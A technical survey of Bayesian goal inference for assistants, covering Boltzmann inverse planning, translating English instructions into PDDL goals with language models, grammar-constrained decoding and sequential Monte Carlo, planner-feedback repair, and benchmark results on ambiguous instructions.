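# Translating Instructions into Formal Goals with Language Models for Bayesian Goal Inference

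## Inferring a goal from words and actions

Goal inference is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do and say. In assistance settings, an assistant, such as a household robot or a helper in a simulated world, watches a person take a few actions, hears an instruction, and assigns a probability to each goal the person might have. A goal is a condition the person wants to bring about, such as having four plates on the table or holding the yellow gem.

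An assistant often can't infer a person's goal from actions alone, because many goals share the same first steps, or from words alone, because speakers leave out what they expect the listener to see. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who puts out three plates and then asks for the forks and knives. The request doesn't specify how many, but the assistant can infer the number from the plates. The paper treats such situations as a kind of assistance game, a two-player game in which the human knows the goal and the assistant has to infer it in order to help.

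### Bayes' rule for goals

The standard way to do the inference is Bayes' rule, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, applied to goals in this form:

P(g | a) ∝ P(a | g) × P(g)

Here g is a goal and a is the person's actions so far. The prior, P(g), is the probability of the goal before the person has moved. The likelihood, P(a | g), is the probability that someone with that goal would act this way. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get the goal posterior, the assistant multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one. All of these quantities also depend on the layout of the world (where the doors and keys are), which the formula leaves out for brevity.

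The prior over goals is a modelling choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made every goal equally likely. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) gave nearby goals a higher prior probability, inversely proportional to the cost of the shortest plan for reaching each goal.

An assistant that is itself part of the scene can misjudge a person's goal if it treats its own behaviour as evidence. For example, if it has stood still so far and assumes the person planned for that, it will drift towards concluding that the person has a goal that doesn't require help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by updating only on what the person does and treating the assistant's own actions as interventions from outside the person's plan.

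### A roughly rational planner

The hard part of the formula is P(a | g), because nobody has data on how often, for example, people who want the yellow gem turn left. Baker and colleagues modeled this probability using a principle of rationality, which says that people tend to pick efficient means to their ends. A planning algorithm can work out which actions are efficient for a given goal, and Bayes' rule can then be used to infer the goal from the actions. The method is called inverse planning because it reasons from actions to goals, whereas planning goes from goals to actions.

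People are not perfectly efficient, so the usual model makes good actions probable and bad ones improbable without ruling anything out. This is the Boltzmann model:

π(a | s, g) = exp(−β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β Q(s, a′))

Here π(a | s, g) is the probability of taking action a in situation s with goal g, and Q(s, a) is the lowest cost of reaching g by a route that begins with a. The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions a′ open to the person. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person prefers lower-cost routes. If one first step leads to the goal in 5 moves and another leads there in 7, a person with β = 0 picks at random, so the better step has probability 0.5. Its probability rises to 0.60 at β = 0.2, 0.88 at β = 1, and 0.998 at β = 3. For a sequence of actions, the model multiplies the probabilities of the individual steps.

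A scenario from Ying and colleagues illustrates the whole calculation. Alice is on an open course with a gold trophy 2 steps east of her, a silver one 3 steps south and a bronze one 5 steps south. She walks 4 steps south, and the task is to infer which trophy she wants.

Suppose that Alice can move in the four compass directions, that routes are compared by their number of steps, that β is 1 and that the three trophies start out equally likely. If she wants bronze, going south always gives a route 2 steps shorter than any of the other three moves, so each southward step has a probability of 0.71. Her first three steps have the same probability if she wants silver, so they don't favour either trophy over the other. She is then at the silver trophy, where every move takes her one step away from it, so if she wants silver, the probability of going south again drops to 0.25. If she wants gold,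 the whole walk has a probability of about 0.00002. Multiplying and normalising gives bronze 0.74, silver 0.26 and gold practically nothing. This overestimates silver, since it ignores that Alice could have picked the trophy up. A prior that favours nearby goals, like the one in NIPE, lowers bronze to 0.63, which is still the highest of the three. Human participants and NIPE also strongly favoured bronze.

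Baker and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing β. A high β is a very good fit for a person who takes the shortest path but a very poor fit for one who wanders, while a low β fits almost everyone moderately well but nobody closely. An assistant doesn't have to choose a single value in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a probability distribution over 33 values of β, from 1/8 to 32, and update it based on the person's behaviour.

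The early evidence for inverse planning came from comparing its inferences with those of human observers. In the first experiment of Baker and colleagues, 16 participants watched animations of an agent moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was when the animation paused partway. As long as the path was about the shortest route to two of the goals, participants split their ratings between those two. Once the agent had passed the obstacle and stepped towards one of them, they settled on that goal. The model's inferences closely matched these shifts. Its best version had β = 2 and allowed a probability of 0.25 that the agent would change its goal after any given action. This supports the claim that people interpret each other's behaviour roughly as the model does. An assistant, however, depends on people behaving as the model assumes, and the experiment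 is weaker evidence for that because the experimenters drew the paths themselves.

Boltzmann noise covers random slips, but not the systematic error of someone who plans only a little way ahead and walks into a dead end. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) replaced the ideal planner with one that searches for a while, acts, and then plans again. Their system inferred goals accurately even from behaviour that included failure and backtracking, and it did better than earlier methods that infer a reward function from behaviour. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, also allowed for mistakes in the goal, the plan and the execution. People may also act on false beliefs, as when someone who wants a cup walks to an empty cupboard, thinking there is one inside. *Adaptive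 Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) keeps the Boltzmann formula but infers the person's beliefs together with the goal.

The other standing difficulty is computation. The assistant has to simulate planning for every candidate goal, so the computation needed for exact inference grows in proportion to the number of goals, as *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) points out. Exact inference is easy when the candidates are three trophies, but hard when they are all the things a person might want in a kitchen.

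### What the formal languages look like

Planners and programs that compute probabilities need goals written in a notation with a fixed meaning, not in English. Three kinds of notation come up repeatedly.

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a standard way of writing down planning problems. Drew McDermott and colleagues developed it for a planning competition, and the original manual is *PDDL* (1998). A PDDL description has two parts. The first, the domain, lists the kinds of action available, each with its preconditions and effects: unlocking a door requires a matching key and leaves the door open. The second, the problem, gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. A goal can be as short as this:

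`(:goal (has person gemB))`

A PDDL description can also supply the costs in the Boltzmann formula. Ying and colleagues gave the description to A* search, a standard algorithm for finding lowest-cost paths, and used the cost of the best plan as Q.

A probabilistic program is ordinary-looking code that makes random choices. In Church, a language built for the purpose, this line picks one of three gems at random:

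`(define goal (uniform-draw '(A B C)))`

The rest of such a program would simulate how a person with that goal behaves. Two more kinds of statement are needed to make inferences from the simulation. A "condition" statement gives a fact that the simulated world must match, and a "query" statement specifies what to find the probability of, given those facts. The simplest method is rejection sampling, which runs the program many times, discards the runs that contradict the facts, and calculates the fraction of the remaining runs in which the queried outcome occurs.

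Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, illustrate this with a tug-of-war tournament. Their program draws each player's strength from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and gives each player some tendency to slack off. Sentences about who beat whom become condition statements. Given that Josh had won all his matches, the system simulated 1,000 worlds consistent with the story and estimated a 23.9% chance that a newcomer, Gabe, would beat him.

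A logical form is a formula that states the meaning of a sentence unambiguously. Wong and colleagues translate "Blake has a brother whose son is named Dana" into code that, in textbook notation, comes to this:

∃x (brother(x, Blake) ∧ son(Dana, x))

The formula means that there is some x such that x is Blake's brother and Dana is x's son. It specifies these relationships exactly without identifying x. The same notation can express "a red key" without specifying which one.

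The three notations can be combined. Wong and colleagues put logical forms inside the condition statements of a probabilistic program, and NIPE puts a PDDL description of the world inside a Bayesian model of the person.

### Two red keys

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran many of their tests in a grid containing locked doors, coloured keys and gems. The person wants one of the gems, and the assistant can help by fetching keys or opening doors. A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates the arithmetic.

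There are three gems, A, B and C, and two red keys. The person is equally likely to want any of the gems. Gem A needs key 1 and gem B needs key 2. Either key works for gem C, and a person who wants C plans to use each with probability one half. The assistant sees the person make a few movements, and the Boltzmann model gives those movements a probability of 0.1 if the goal is A, 0.8 if it is B and 0.1 if it is C.

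| Goal | Key needed | Prior | Probability of the movements | Product | Goal posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | key 1 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.1 |
| B | key 2 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.8 |
| C | either | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.1 |

The actions alone give B a posterior of 0.8. The last column matches the fourth only because the priors are equal and the three likelihoods add up to one. If the priors had been 0.6 for A and 0.2 each for B and C, the same actions would have given posteriors of 0.25 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.08 for C.

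The assistant needs to know that B has a probability of 0.8, because treating B as certain can lead it to choose a worse action. Fetching key 2 is right if the person wants B or C and wrong if the person wants A, so it fails with probability 0.1. If a wrong key wastes 20 steps and a clarifying question wastes 1, fetching key 2 immediately wastes 2 steps on average, so asking first is better. An assistant that treated B as certain would calculate no risk of fetching the wrong key, so it would not ask.

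Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant chooses by this kind of expected cost, weighting the cost under each goal by that goal's probability. They leave clarifying questions to future work. In one test problem, the person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two. The assistant picks the one that leads to both of the gems the person might want.

Keeping the whole distribution also lets later evidence outweigh earlier evidence. Suppose A has probability 0.1 and B has probability 0.8, and the person's next action is 16 times as probable under A as under B. A then becomes twice as probable as B, but an assistant that had already discarded A could not reach that conclusion.

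The person then says, "get me the red key." The assistant can use a language model to include this utterance in the inference in two ways. In translation, the model turns the words into a formal expression, such as a PDDL goal in which the person has a red key, and the inference treats that expression as evidence about what the person wants. In direct likelihood scoring, the assistant works out what the person would plan under each candidate goal, summarizes a few of the planned actions as a formal command, and has the model estimate how likely a speaker with that command in mind would be to say those exact words. NIPE and the tug-of-war system use translation, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use direct likelihood scoring. Zhi-Xuan's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, describes this second method as using language models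 as likelihood functions.

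## Getting a translation and checking it

To translate an instruction, an assistant builds a prompt, draws one or more outputs from the language model, and checks them before using them as evidence. Blocks World, a standard test problem in which a robot arm stacks blocks on a table, has goals short enough to follow through all of these steps. Suppose a red, a blue and a green block are on the table and a person says, "Put the red block on the blue one and the blue one on the green one." A correct translation is:

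`(:goal (and (on red blue) (on blue green)))`

### What the prompt contains

In this goal, `on` is a predicate, meaning a property or relation that the PDDL domain defines, and the colours are object names. A planner can't use a goal containing `on-top` if the domain only has `on`, so the prompt has to supply the predicates and object names. It usually also includes a few examples of English descriptions with their correct PDDL.

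Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*, gave versions of GPT-3.5 a prompt of this kind, consisting of the domain in PDDL, some correct example translations, and the new goal in English. They treated the answer as a sample from a probability distribution over goals, where q(z|u) is the probability that the translator (the language model) produces translation z for utterance u. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but newer prompts have much the same parts.

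Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) present a recent prompt in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*. They work at Filuta AI, a company that uses planning software to test video games, and they wanted testers to be able to write goals in plain English. They revised the prompt after early trials. It first included the whole problem file, with every fact about the starting state, but accuracy fell on large problems, so they replaced the file with a list of objects and their types. The models also tended to write goals for requests that the domain couldn't express, so the researchers listed reasons why a request might be untranslatable and gave the models a fixed reply for such cases. They also asked for simple goals, because convoluted ones were often wrong.

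Leaving out the starting state works when the person names the objects and says where they should end up, but not for "turn the tower upside down", because the correct goal depends on the current order of the blocks.

Example pairs usually help, but not always. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, added one example from the same domain to prompts for GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. The share of first drafts with the right meaning rose from 18% to 40% on one benchmark but fell from 84% to 71% on another.

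### Discarding invalid outputs

Even with the right vocabulary in the prompt, a language model can produce text that isn't valid PDDL. The simplest remedy is rejection sampling, in which the assistant keeps drawing translations from the model until one passes a parser (a program that checks whether text follows PDDL's syntax rules). If the translation is a probabilistic program, the assistant can instead check whether the code runs without an error.

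The outputs that survive have the same relative probabilities as before, so rejection sampling doesn't favour one valid translation over another. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, take this distribution as the target that other methods should approximate. In the notation used here, it is:

target(z) = q(z|u) × Φ(z) / Z

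Φ(z) is 1 if the translation z passes the test and 0 if it fails, and Z is the total probability of the translations that pass. Getting one that passes takes 1/Z draws on average, which is 2 if half of the draws pass and 100 if one in a hundred does.

Getting a valid translation takes more computation when the goal is long. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a single bad token can invalidate the whole output. If a goal has 60 tokens and each has a 2% chance of breaking the formal language's rules, only about 30% of outputs are valid.

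### Why masking distorts the probabilities

Grammar-constrained decoding ensures that every finished output is well formed. Before each token, a program uses the PDDL grammar to work out which tokens could still lead to a legal goal. It then masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

Masking is flawed because it checks only the next token. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) show this by having a model continue the phrase "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. One masked output was "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". "Mortg" is within the limit, but the model has no natural way to continue after it.

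In a PDDL goal, the same flaw can change the meaning. Blocks World has the predicate `on` for a block resting on another block and `on-table` for one resting on the table. Suppose the person says, "Put the red block on the blue one", and the model has so far written `(on`. In this invented example, the model gives probability 0.4 to a space, which leads to the correct `(on red blue)`, and 0.6 to a hyphen. After the hyphen, it gives 0.95 to `top` and 0.05 to `table`. The domain has no `on-top`, but the mask allows the hyphen because `on-table` also starts with `on-`. The mask then removes `top`, so `table` becomes certain.

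| Next character | Probability | Share of continuations that are legal | Product | Result of rejection sampling | Result of masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| space, giving `(on red blue)` | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.4 |
| hyphen, giving `(on-table red)` | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.6 |

Masking has replaced an error that a parser would have caught with a valid goal that has the wrong meaning, and raised that goal's probability from 0.07 to 0.6.

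The third column of the table contains the correction. At each step, the program adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the legal tokens before masking. The product of these sums is the output's weight, here 1 for the correct goal and 0.05 for the wrong one. Weighting the masked outputs recovers the probabilities that rejection sampling would have given. The weights require almost no extra computation, because masking already calculates the sums. Lew and colleagues describe them as a form of hindsight, since they penalise an output when the model gave little probability to legal ways of continuing it.

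### How sequential Monte Carlo uses the weights

If the program only applies the weights at the end, it may find that it has spent most of its effort on outputs that hardly count. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) applies them while the model is still writing. It works with a set of partial outputs, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each particle by one token, using the mask.
2. Multiply its weight by the probability that the model gave to the legal tokens.
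3. Draw a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to the weights, so that promising particles get copied and unpromising ones disappear.

If the example used ten particles, about six would take the hyphen and four the space. One token later, the six have a combined weight of 0.3 and the four a combined weight of 4. After the redraw, on average 9.3 of the ten particles are copies of the correct beginning, and nearly all further computation goes into finishing it. In practice, Loula and colleagues skip the third step unless a few particles hold most of the weight.

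They also use SMC for checks that are too slow for masking. A mask has to test tens of thousands of possible tokens at every step, which is practical for a grammar but not for a simulation. SMC runs the slow check only on each particle's chosen extension and multiplies the result into that particle's weight. For planning goals, the check simulated a plan and tested whether the final state agreed with the part of the goal the model had written so far.

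Loula and colleagues tested the methods on Blocks World problems with up to ten objects, using ten particles and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They scored each method by the share of the total weight on correct goals.

| Method | Accuracy on goals |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 6.3% |
| Masking | 8.6% |
| Masking, with weights applied at the end | 8.3% |
| SMC with the grammar only | 40.1% |
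| SMC with the grammar and the simulated plan | 41.9% |

Correcting the weights at the end made no difference here, so the improvement came from redrawing the particles along the way. This is likely because reweighting cannot produce a correct goal if none of the ten finished goals is correct, whereas redrawing gives the model more attempts at continuing a good beginning.

The simulation used the known correct plan, which an assistant still inferring the goal wouldn't have. The accuracy result doesn't depend on this, because SMC with only the grammar did about as well. However, an assistant might also want to use the weights as a measure of confidence, and the evidence for that is weaker. The weights from the full method, which used the correct plan, correlated strongly with correctness (0.79). Without the plan or the redrawing, the correlation was 0.14.

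### Well formed, solvable and correct

A translation has to meet three separate standards. It has to be well formed, so that a parser can read it and it uses only predicates and objects that exist. It should usually be solvable, meaning that a planner can find actions that achieve it. And it has to mean what the person said. Here are four possible translations of the instruction to put red on blue and blue on green:

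| Translation | Well formed? | Solvable? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(:goal (and (on red blue) (on blue green))` | No, a bracket is missing | No | No |
| `(:goal (and (on red blue) (on blue red)))` | Yes | No, each block would have to be on top of the other | No |
| `(:goal (and (on blue red) (on green blue)))` | Yes | Yes | No, the tower is upside down |
| `(:goal (and (on red blue) (on blue green)))` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

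In the third row, the translator has swapped the two blocks in each fact. A planner solves this goal in four steps: pick up the blue block, put it on the red one, pick up the green block, and put it on the blue one. The resulting tower has green at the top, but the person wanted red there. The correct goal also takes four steps, so the plan's length does not reveal the mistake. A plan validator, a program that checks that each action is legal and that the plan reaches the stated goal, would also accept this plan.

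Researchers measure how often translations are correct by comparing them with a reference translation. Goals that are written differently can be equivalent, so comparing the text isn't enough. For example, adding `(on-table green)` to the correct goal doesn't change its meaning, since the green block has to be on the table if the other two are stacked on it.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that checks whether two planning problems are equivalent. The algorithm represents each problem as a graph of objects and facts, and adds every fact that must be true whenever the goal is met. It then looks for a one-to-one matching between the objects that makes the two graphs identical. If the instruction is to build a tower of three unspecified blocks, the algorithm accepts any choice of blocks.

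The benchmark contains 145,918 pairs of template-generated English descriptions and PDDL problems from three domains. Of the problems that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. A system that only checked whether a planner could solve each problem would therefore have accepted almost four translations for every correct one. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised the best open model's share of correct translations to 34.2%.

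These figures probably understate how well the same models would translate a goal alone. Zuo and colleagues asked for the complete problem, including the starting state, which an assistant can often observe or read from a simulator. In many of the errors, the models assigned types to objects in domains that don't use types, and accuracy rose sharply when the researchers ignored these errors. Such an error makes the file wrong for the domain but doesn't mean the model misunderstood what the person wanted.

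### Planner feedback and repair

An assistant can send a faulty translation back to the language model with a description of the fault instead of discarding it. Unlike masking and SMC, this doesn't require the model's token probabilities, so it works with commercial models that only return text.

Rosa and colleagues built a loop of this kind for complete planning problems. A parser reads the draft, and a second program checks that it declares every object and uses the domain's predicates correctly. A planner then looks for a plan, and a validator checks it. Finally, a separate language model call, the critic, compares the draft with the English description. If any check fails, the translator receives its previous draft and the diagnostics, with instructions to change as little as possible. It gets up to three attempts. The researchers compared the results with reference translations only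 afterwards, since an assistant in use wouldn't have any.

The following results are for Planetarium problems, with about 60 per model and no example pair in the prompt. "Accepted" means the draft passed all five checks, and "correct" means it was equivalent to the reference.

| Model | Accepted, first draft | Accepted, after repair | Correct, first draft | Correct, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
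| GPT-4.1-mini | 33% | 50% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The choice of model made far more difference than repair did. For the two stronger models, the large gap that Zuo and colleagues found in 2024 has almost closed in these domains. However, Planetarium's problems and answers have been public since then and could have been in the training data. Some of the gap also remains. All 59 of GPT-5.5's completed problems passed every check, but four weren't equivalent to the reference.

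Repair can also damage a correct translation. In three other domains, 67% of GPT-4.1-mini's first drafts matched the reference, but only 57% did after repair. The critic is a plausible cause, since rejecting a correct draft prompts the translator to change it. When the researchers reviewed 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 13. Of the 12 drafts it had rejected, 8 were faithful to the description. In one of these, a crate was resting on another crate and was also "clear". The critic treated this as a contradiction, but "clear" in that domain means that nothing is on top of the crate.

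The critic also accepted three unfaithful drafts. One description asked for a rover to collect and report a soil sample while recharging as few times as possible. The draft was well formed and solvable, like the upside-down tower, and it had the right goal, but it left out the part about recharging.

Translation accuracy is harder to judge in PDDL 2.1, an extension of the language that covers time and numerical quantities, because Rosa and colleagues had no test of equivalence for these domains. They used a stricter test that requires the same facts as the reference, allowing only object names to differ, so it rejects some equivalent translations. 98% of GPT-5.5's problems passed all the checks, but only 7% matched the reference under this test. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 93% and 25%. True accuracy is probably higher than these match rates, since on Planetarium the strict test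 passed 81% of GPT-5.5's final problems, while the equivalence test passed 93%.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, combined repair with fine-tuning. Their loop uses a validator and a planner but no critic, and allows up to five rounds of repair. They tested four open models on 1,000 problems from 13 domains, using English descriptions generated from templates. The table gives the percentage of well-formed outputs that a planner could solve.

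| Model | Original model | After fine-tuning | With fine-tuning and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 32.4% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 37.5% | 29.7% | 37.6% |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement in the first three models. It made GPT-OSS worse, and repair only returned that model to its original performance. The percentages leave out malformed outputs. With those included, about 69% of the final Llama outputs were solvable. Performance fell as problems got larger, and with 40 objects, planner success was about 42% even with repair.

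Planner feedback is most useful when the error prevents the planner from finding a plan. Jiang and colleagues describe a delivery problem in which the draft omits the connection between two locations. The truck can't move, so the planner fails, and the diagnostics point to the missing fact. In the upside-down tower example, by contrast, the planner doesn't fail, so it reports no error.

Even when the planner does fail, changing the goal to make it solvable may not make it correct. The goal in the second row of the earlier table, with red on blue and blue on red, becomes solvable if the translator deletes either half, but neither version is what the person asked for. A person can also ask for something impossible. The correct translation is then unsolvable, and a repair loop that runs until the planner finds a plan will replace it with a goal the person never had. An assistant can reduce this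 risk by rechecking the translation when the planner fails, without requiring every translation to be solvable.

### Accuracy on goals written by people

Most of these tests use descriptions generated from templates, which are more regular than ordinary speech. Balyo and colleagues instead collected 90 goals from employees of their company. Most of the goals were written by people who had no experience with PDDL and couldn't see the domain. The translators only had to write the goal, since the software can read the starting state from the game.

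Half of the goals were impossible to express in the given domain, and the correct response to those was to say so. In the shooting game, for instance, the domain tracks weapons, ammunition and health. "Reduce the gun's total ammo to zero" can therefore be translated, but "jump ten times" can't, because the domain doesn't track jumps.

| Model | Correct | Wrote a goal for an inexpressible request | Refused an expressible request | Average time |
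|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 | 1.6 s |
| o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 | 11.5 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 | 4.1 s |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 | 8.3 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 | 15.8 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 | 5.5 s |

The best model made four errors and the worst made seven, so the test is too small to rank them. The percentages imply 33 errors across the six models. In 18, the model wrote a goal for a request that had no translation, and in 9 it refused a request that had one. Only one output had invalid syntax. In the other five, the model wrote a valid goal with the wrong meaning for a request that could be translated.

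The most common error is serious for goal inference because the output can look normal. One of the inexpressible requests was to eliminate a bot with a shotgun. A translator could respond with a goal in which the bot is dead, leaving out the shotgun. A parser and a planner would both accept that goal, and the assistant would have no sign that part of the request was missing.

There are reasons to expect lower accuracy elsewhere. Four of the eight domains came from planning competitions, and their goals are already close to PDDL, such as a list of which car to park at which kerb. The researchers also refined their prompt through trials, and they don't describe holding back any goals for the final test. For the inexpressible goals, they counted any refusal as correct without checking the explanation.

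The testers were also trying to state their goals completely, while a person talking to an assistant in the same room leaves out whatever seems obvious. The translator is prompted to refuse requests that are too ambiguous, and the inexpressible goals include an order to build five tanks, where "tank" is deliberately ambiguous. By that rule, someone who asked for the red key in a room with two red keys would be refused, even if their movements had made it fairly clear which key they needed.

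## Ambiguous instructions and the range of translations

An assistant can keep several translations of an ambiguous instruction, each with a probability, instead of refusing it. It could draw many samples from the translator's distribution, q(z|u), and use the frequency of each meaning as its probability. This works only if the distribution reflects the ambiguity. If half of all speakers would mean one thing by a sentence and half another, about half of the samples should have each meaning.

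### Structure, reference and omission

An instruction has an ambiguous structure when a listener can connect its words in more than one way. For example, "Put the red block on the blue block on the table" has an attachment ambiguity. The goal is `(on-table red)` if "on the blue block" describes where the red block is now, and `(on red blue)` if it describes where the red block should go. Pronouns can also be ambiguous. In "take the key out of the box and put it by the door", "it" could be the key or the box.

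Scope ambiguity concerns how words like "every" and "a" interact. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) gives the example "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area." This could mean that every rover can avoid all hazardous areas, or that there is one particular hazardous area that every rover can avoid, in which case a rover could drive through the others.

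"Get me the red key" has a single structure, but its reference is ambiguous in a room with two red keys. A PDDL goal can leave the choice open:

`(:goal (exists (?k - key) (and (red ?k) (has person ?k))))`

Either key satisfies this goal, although the person may need the one that opens a particular door. If the translator instead writes `(has person key1)`, it has chosen a specific key without any basis in the instruction's wording.

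Other instructions leave out a detail. The request for forks and knives, for example, doesn't specify how many, so the translator has to choose a number or write a goal without one. It can't work out the number by counting the plates if its prompt leaves out the starting state.

Structural ambiguity is common even in sentences that researchers have collected for translation into logic. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites an audit of such collections in which up to 48% of the sentences had more than one legitimate meaning.

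### The AmP study

*Zero and Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme, 2023) tested whether language models produce both meanings of an ambiguous sentence. Its dataset, AmP ("ambiguous parsing"), covers five types of structural ambiguity and pairs each sentence with two logical forms.

| Type | Example | One reading | The other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
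| Attachment | The man saw the boy with the telescope | The boy had the telescope | The man used the telescope |
| Scope | Every cow saw a dog | All the cows saw the same dog | They may have seen different dogs |
| Inverse scope | A cow saw every dog | One cow saw all the dogs | Different cows may have seen different dogs |
| Pronoun | Mary saw the woman and she smiled | Mary smiled | The woman smiled |
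| Conjunction | The man drank and ate or swam | He either drank and ate, or swam | He drank, and he either ate or swam |

In one experiment, the prompt showed how to translate the parts needed to build both logical forms but included no ambiguous sentence. For attachment ambiguity, it gave separate translations of "the boy saw the man", "the boy saw with the telescope" and "the boy with the telescope". The researchers tested 200 sentences of each ambiguity type and counted how often a model's top five outputs included both correct logical forms.

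| Model | Attachment, scope and inverse scope | Pronoun | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codegen 350M | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Codegen 2B | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Codegen 6B | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Codegen 16B | 0% | 3.5% | 15% |
| Llama 13B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0% | 4% | 9.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The top five outputs tended to be variations on a single logical form. Some of the zeros reflect a more basic failure, since Llama and the smallest Codegen models rarely or never wrote either logical form correctly. GPT-3.5's result is more informative because the model could do the translation. It produced one of the two readings almost perfectly for attachment and scope, but it never gave both readings of the same sentence.

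The researchers also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two readings. They fed each correct logical form through the model, found its least probable token, and used that token's probability, m, as the score for the whole formula:

P(reading 1) = m₁ / (m₁ + m₂)

They scored each formula by its lowest token probability because multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gave both formulas very low scores. However, the product determines how often the translator writes a formula, and the two methods can rank formulas differently. Suppose one formula has a single doubtful token with probability 0.3, the other has two with probability 0.4 each, and all the other tokens are nearly certain. Normalized over the two formulas, the minimum gives the first a probability of 0.43, but the product gives it 0.65. An assistant that needs q(z|u) therefore can't use the minimum in place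 of the product.

By this measure, the models assigned nearly all the probability to one reading for three of the five types, but split it more evenly for pronouns and conjunctions.

People also have preferred readings, so a lopsided distribution isn't necessarily wrong. To check, the researchers asked three annotators to interpret each of 80 sentences, covering every type except conjunctions. All three agreed on 42 of them. For attachment sentences, the annotators' preference depended on the particular words. Codegen 16B, the largest Codegen model, mostly favored the same readings as the annotators on the other three types. But within both the attachment and scope types, it gave almost every sentence the same extreme probability, regardless of the words.

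The models did much better when the prompt showed the ambiguity. In a second experiment, each prompt contained ten translated sentences of the type being tested. The number translated using the first reading ranged from zero to ten, and the researchers measured how closely the model's outputs followed that proportion. For scope and inverse scope, Codegen 2B followed it almost perfectly.

The probabilities followed the prompt less consistently. The researchers measured the squared difference between the probability of a reading and its share of the prompt, so lower scores are better. Codegen 16B scored 0.03 on both scope types but 0.10 on pronouns. A model that always answered 0.5 would also score 0.10, so the pronoun result is no evidence that the probabilities followed the prompt.

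An assistant's designer could therefore get both readings by putting examples of both in the prompt. But the designer would then be setting the proportions of the two readings, and those proportions would be weak evidence of what this particular speaker is likely to mean.

### Newer models and missing readings

The models in AmP date from 2022 and 2023. Later tests have mostly used questions about databases, where the translation is a query in SQL, the standard database language. Ambrosia, one such test set, includes ambiguities of scope and attachment as well as vague wording. In "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", for example, the budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers.

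Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Disambiguate First, Parse Later*, asked Llama 3.1 8B for all the SQL queries that an ambiguous question from the Ambrosia dataset could mean. It found the full set for 0.9% of the questions. When the model first wrote out the readings in English and a second model translated each one, the figure rose to 16.9%. The second model was larger and specialised in code, so some of the improvement comes from better SQL. Given readings written by people, the second model translated all of them correctly for only 49% of the questions.

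Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, prompted a larger model, Qwen3 235B, to list every reading with its query. It covered all the readings for only 18.3% of Ambrosia's ambiguous questions, and its reasoning variant did so for 12.2%. The standard version found the correct query for about three quarters of the unambiguous questions, so errors in writing SQL explain only part of the shortfall. Both versions did better on ambiguous questions about a conversation, finding all the answers for 45.5% and 50.4%.

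Saparina and Lapata then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3 4B, by rewarding it for covering all the valid answers to ambiguous questions and for adding no spurious ones to clear questions. It covered all the readings for 74.1% of the ambiguous Ambrosia questions. On a dataset it hadn't trained on, it reached 49.1%, compared with 38.2% for the 235B model without this training. Sampling repeatedly from a model didn't recover the missing readings, and they conclude that a model's output distribution doesn't inherently capture ambiguity.

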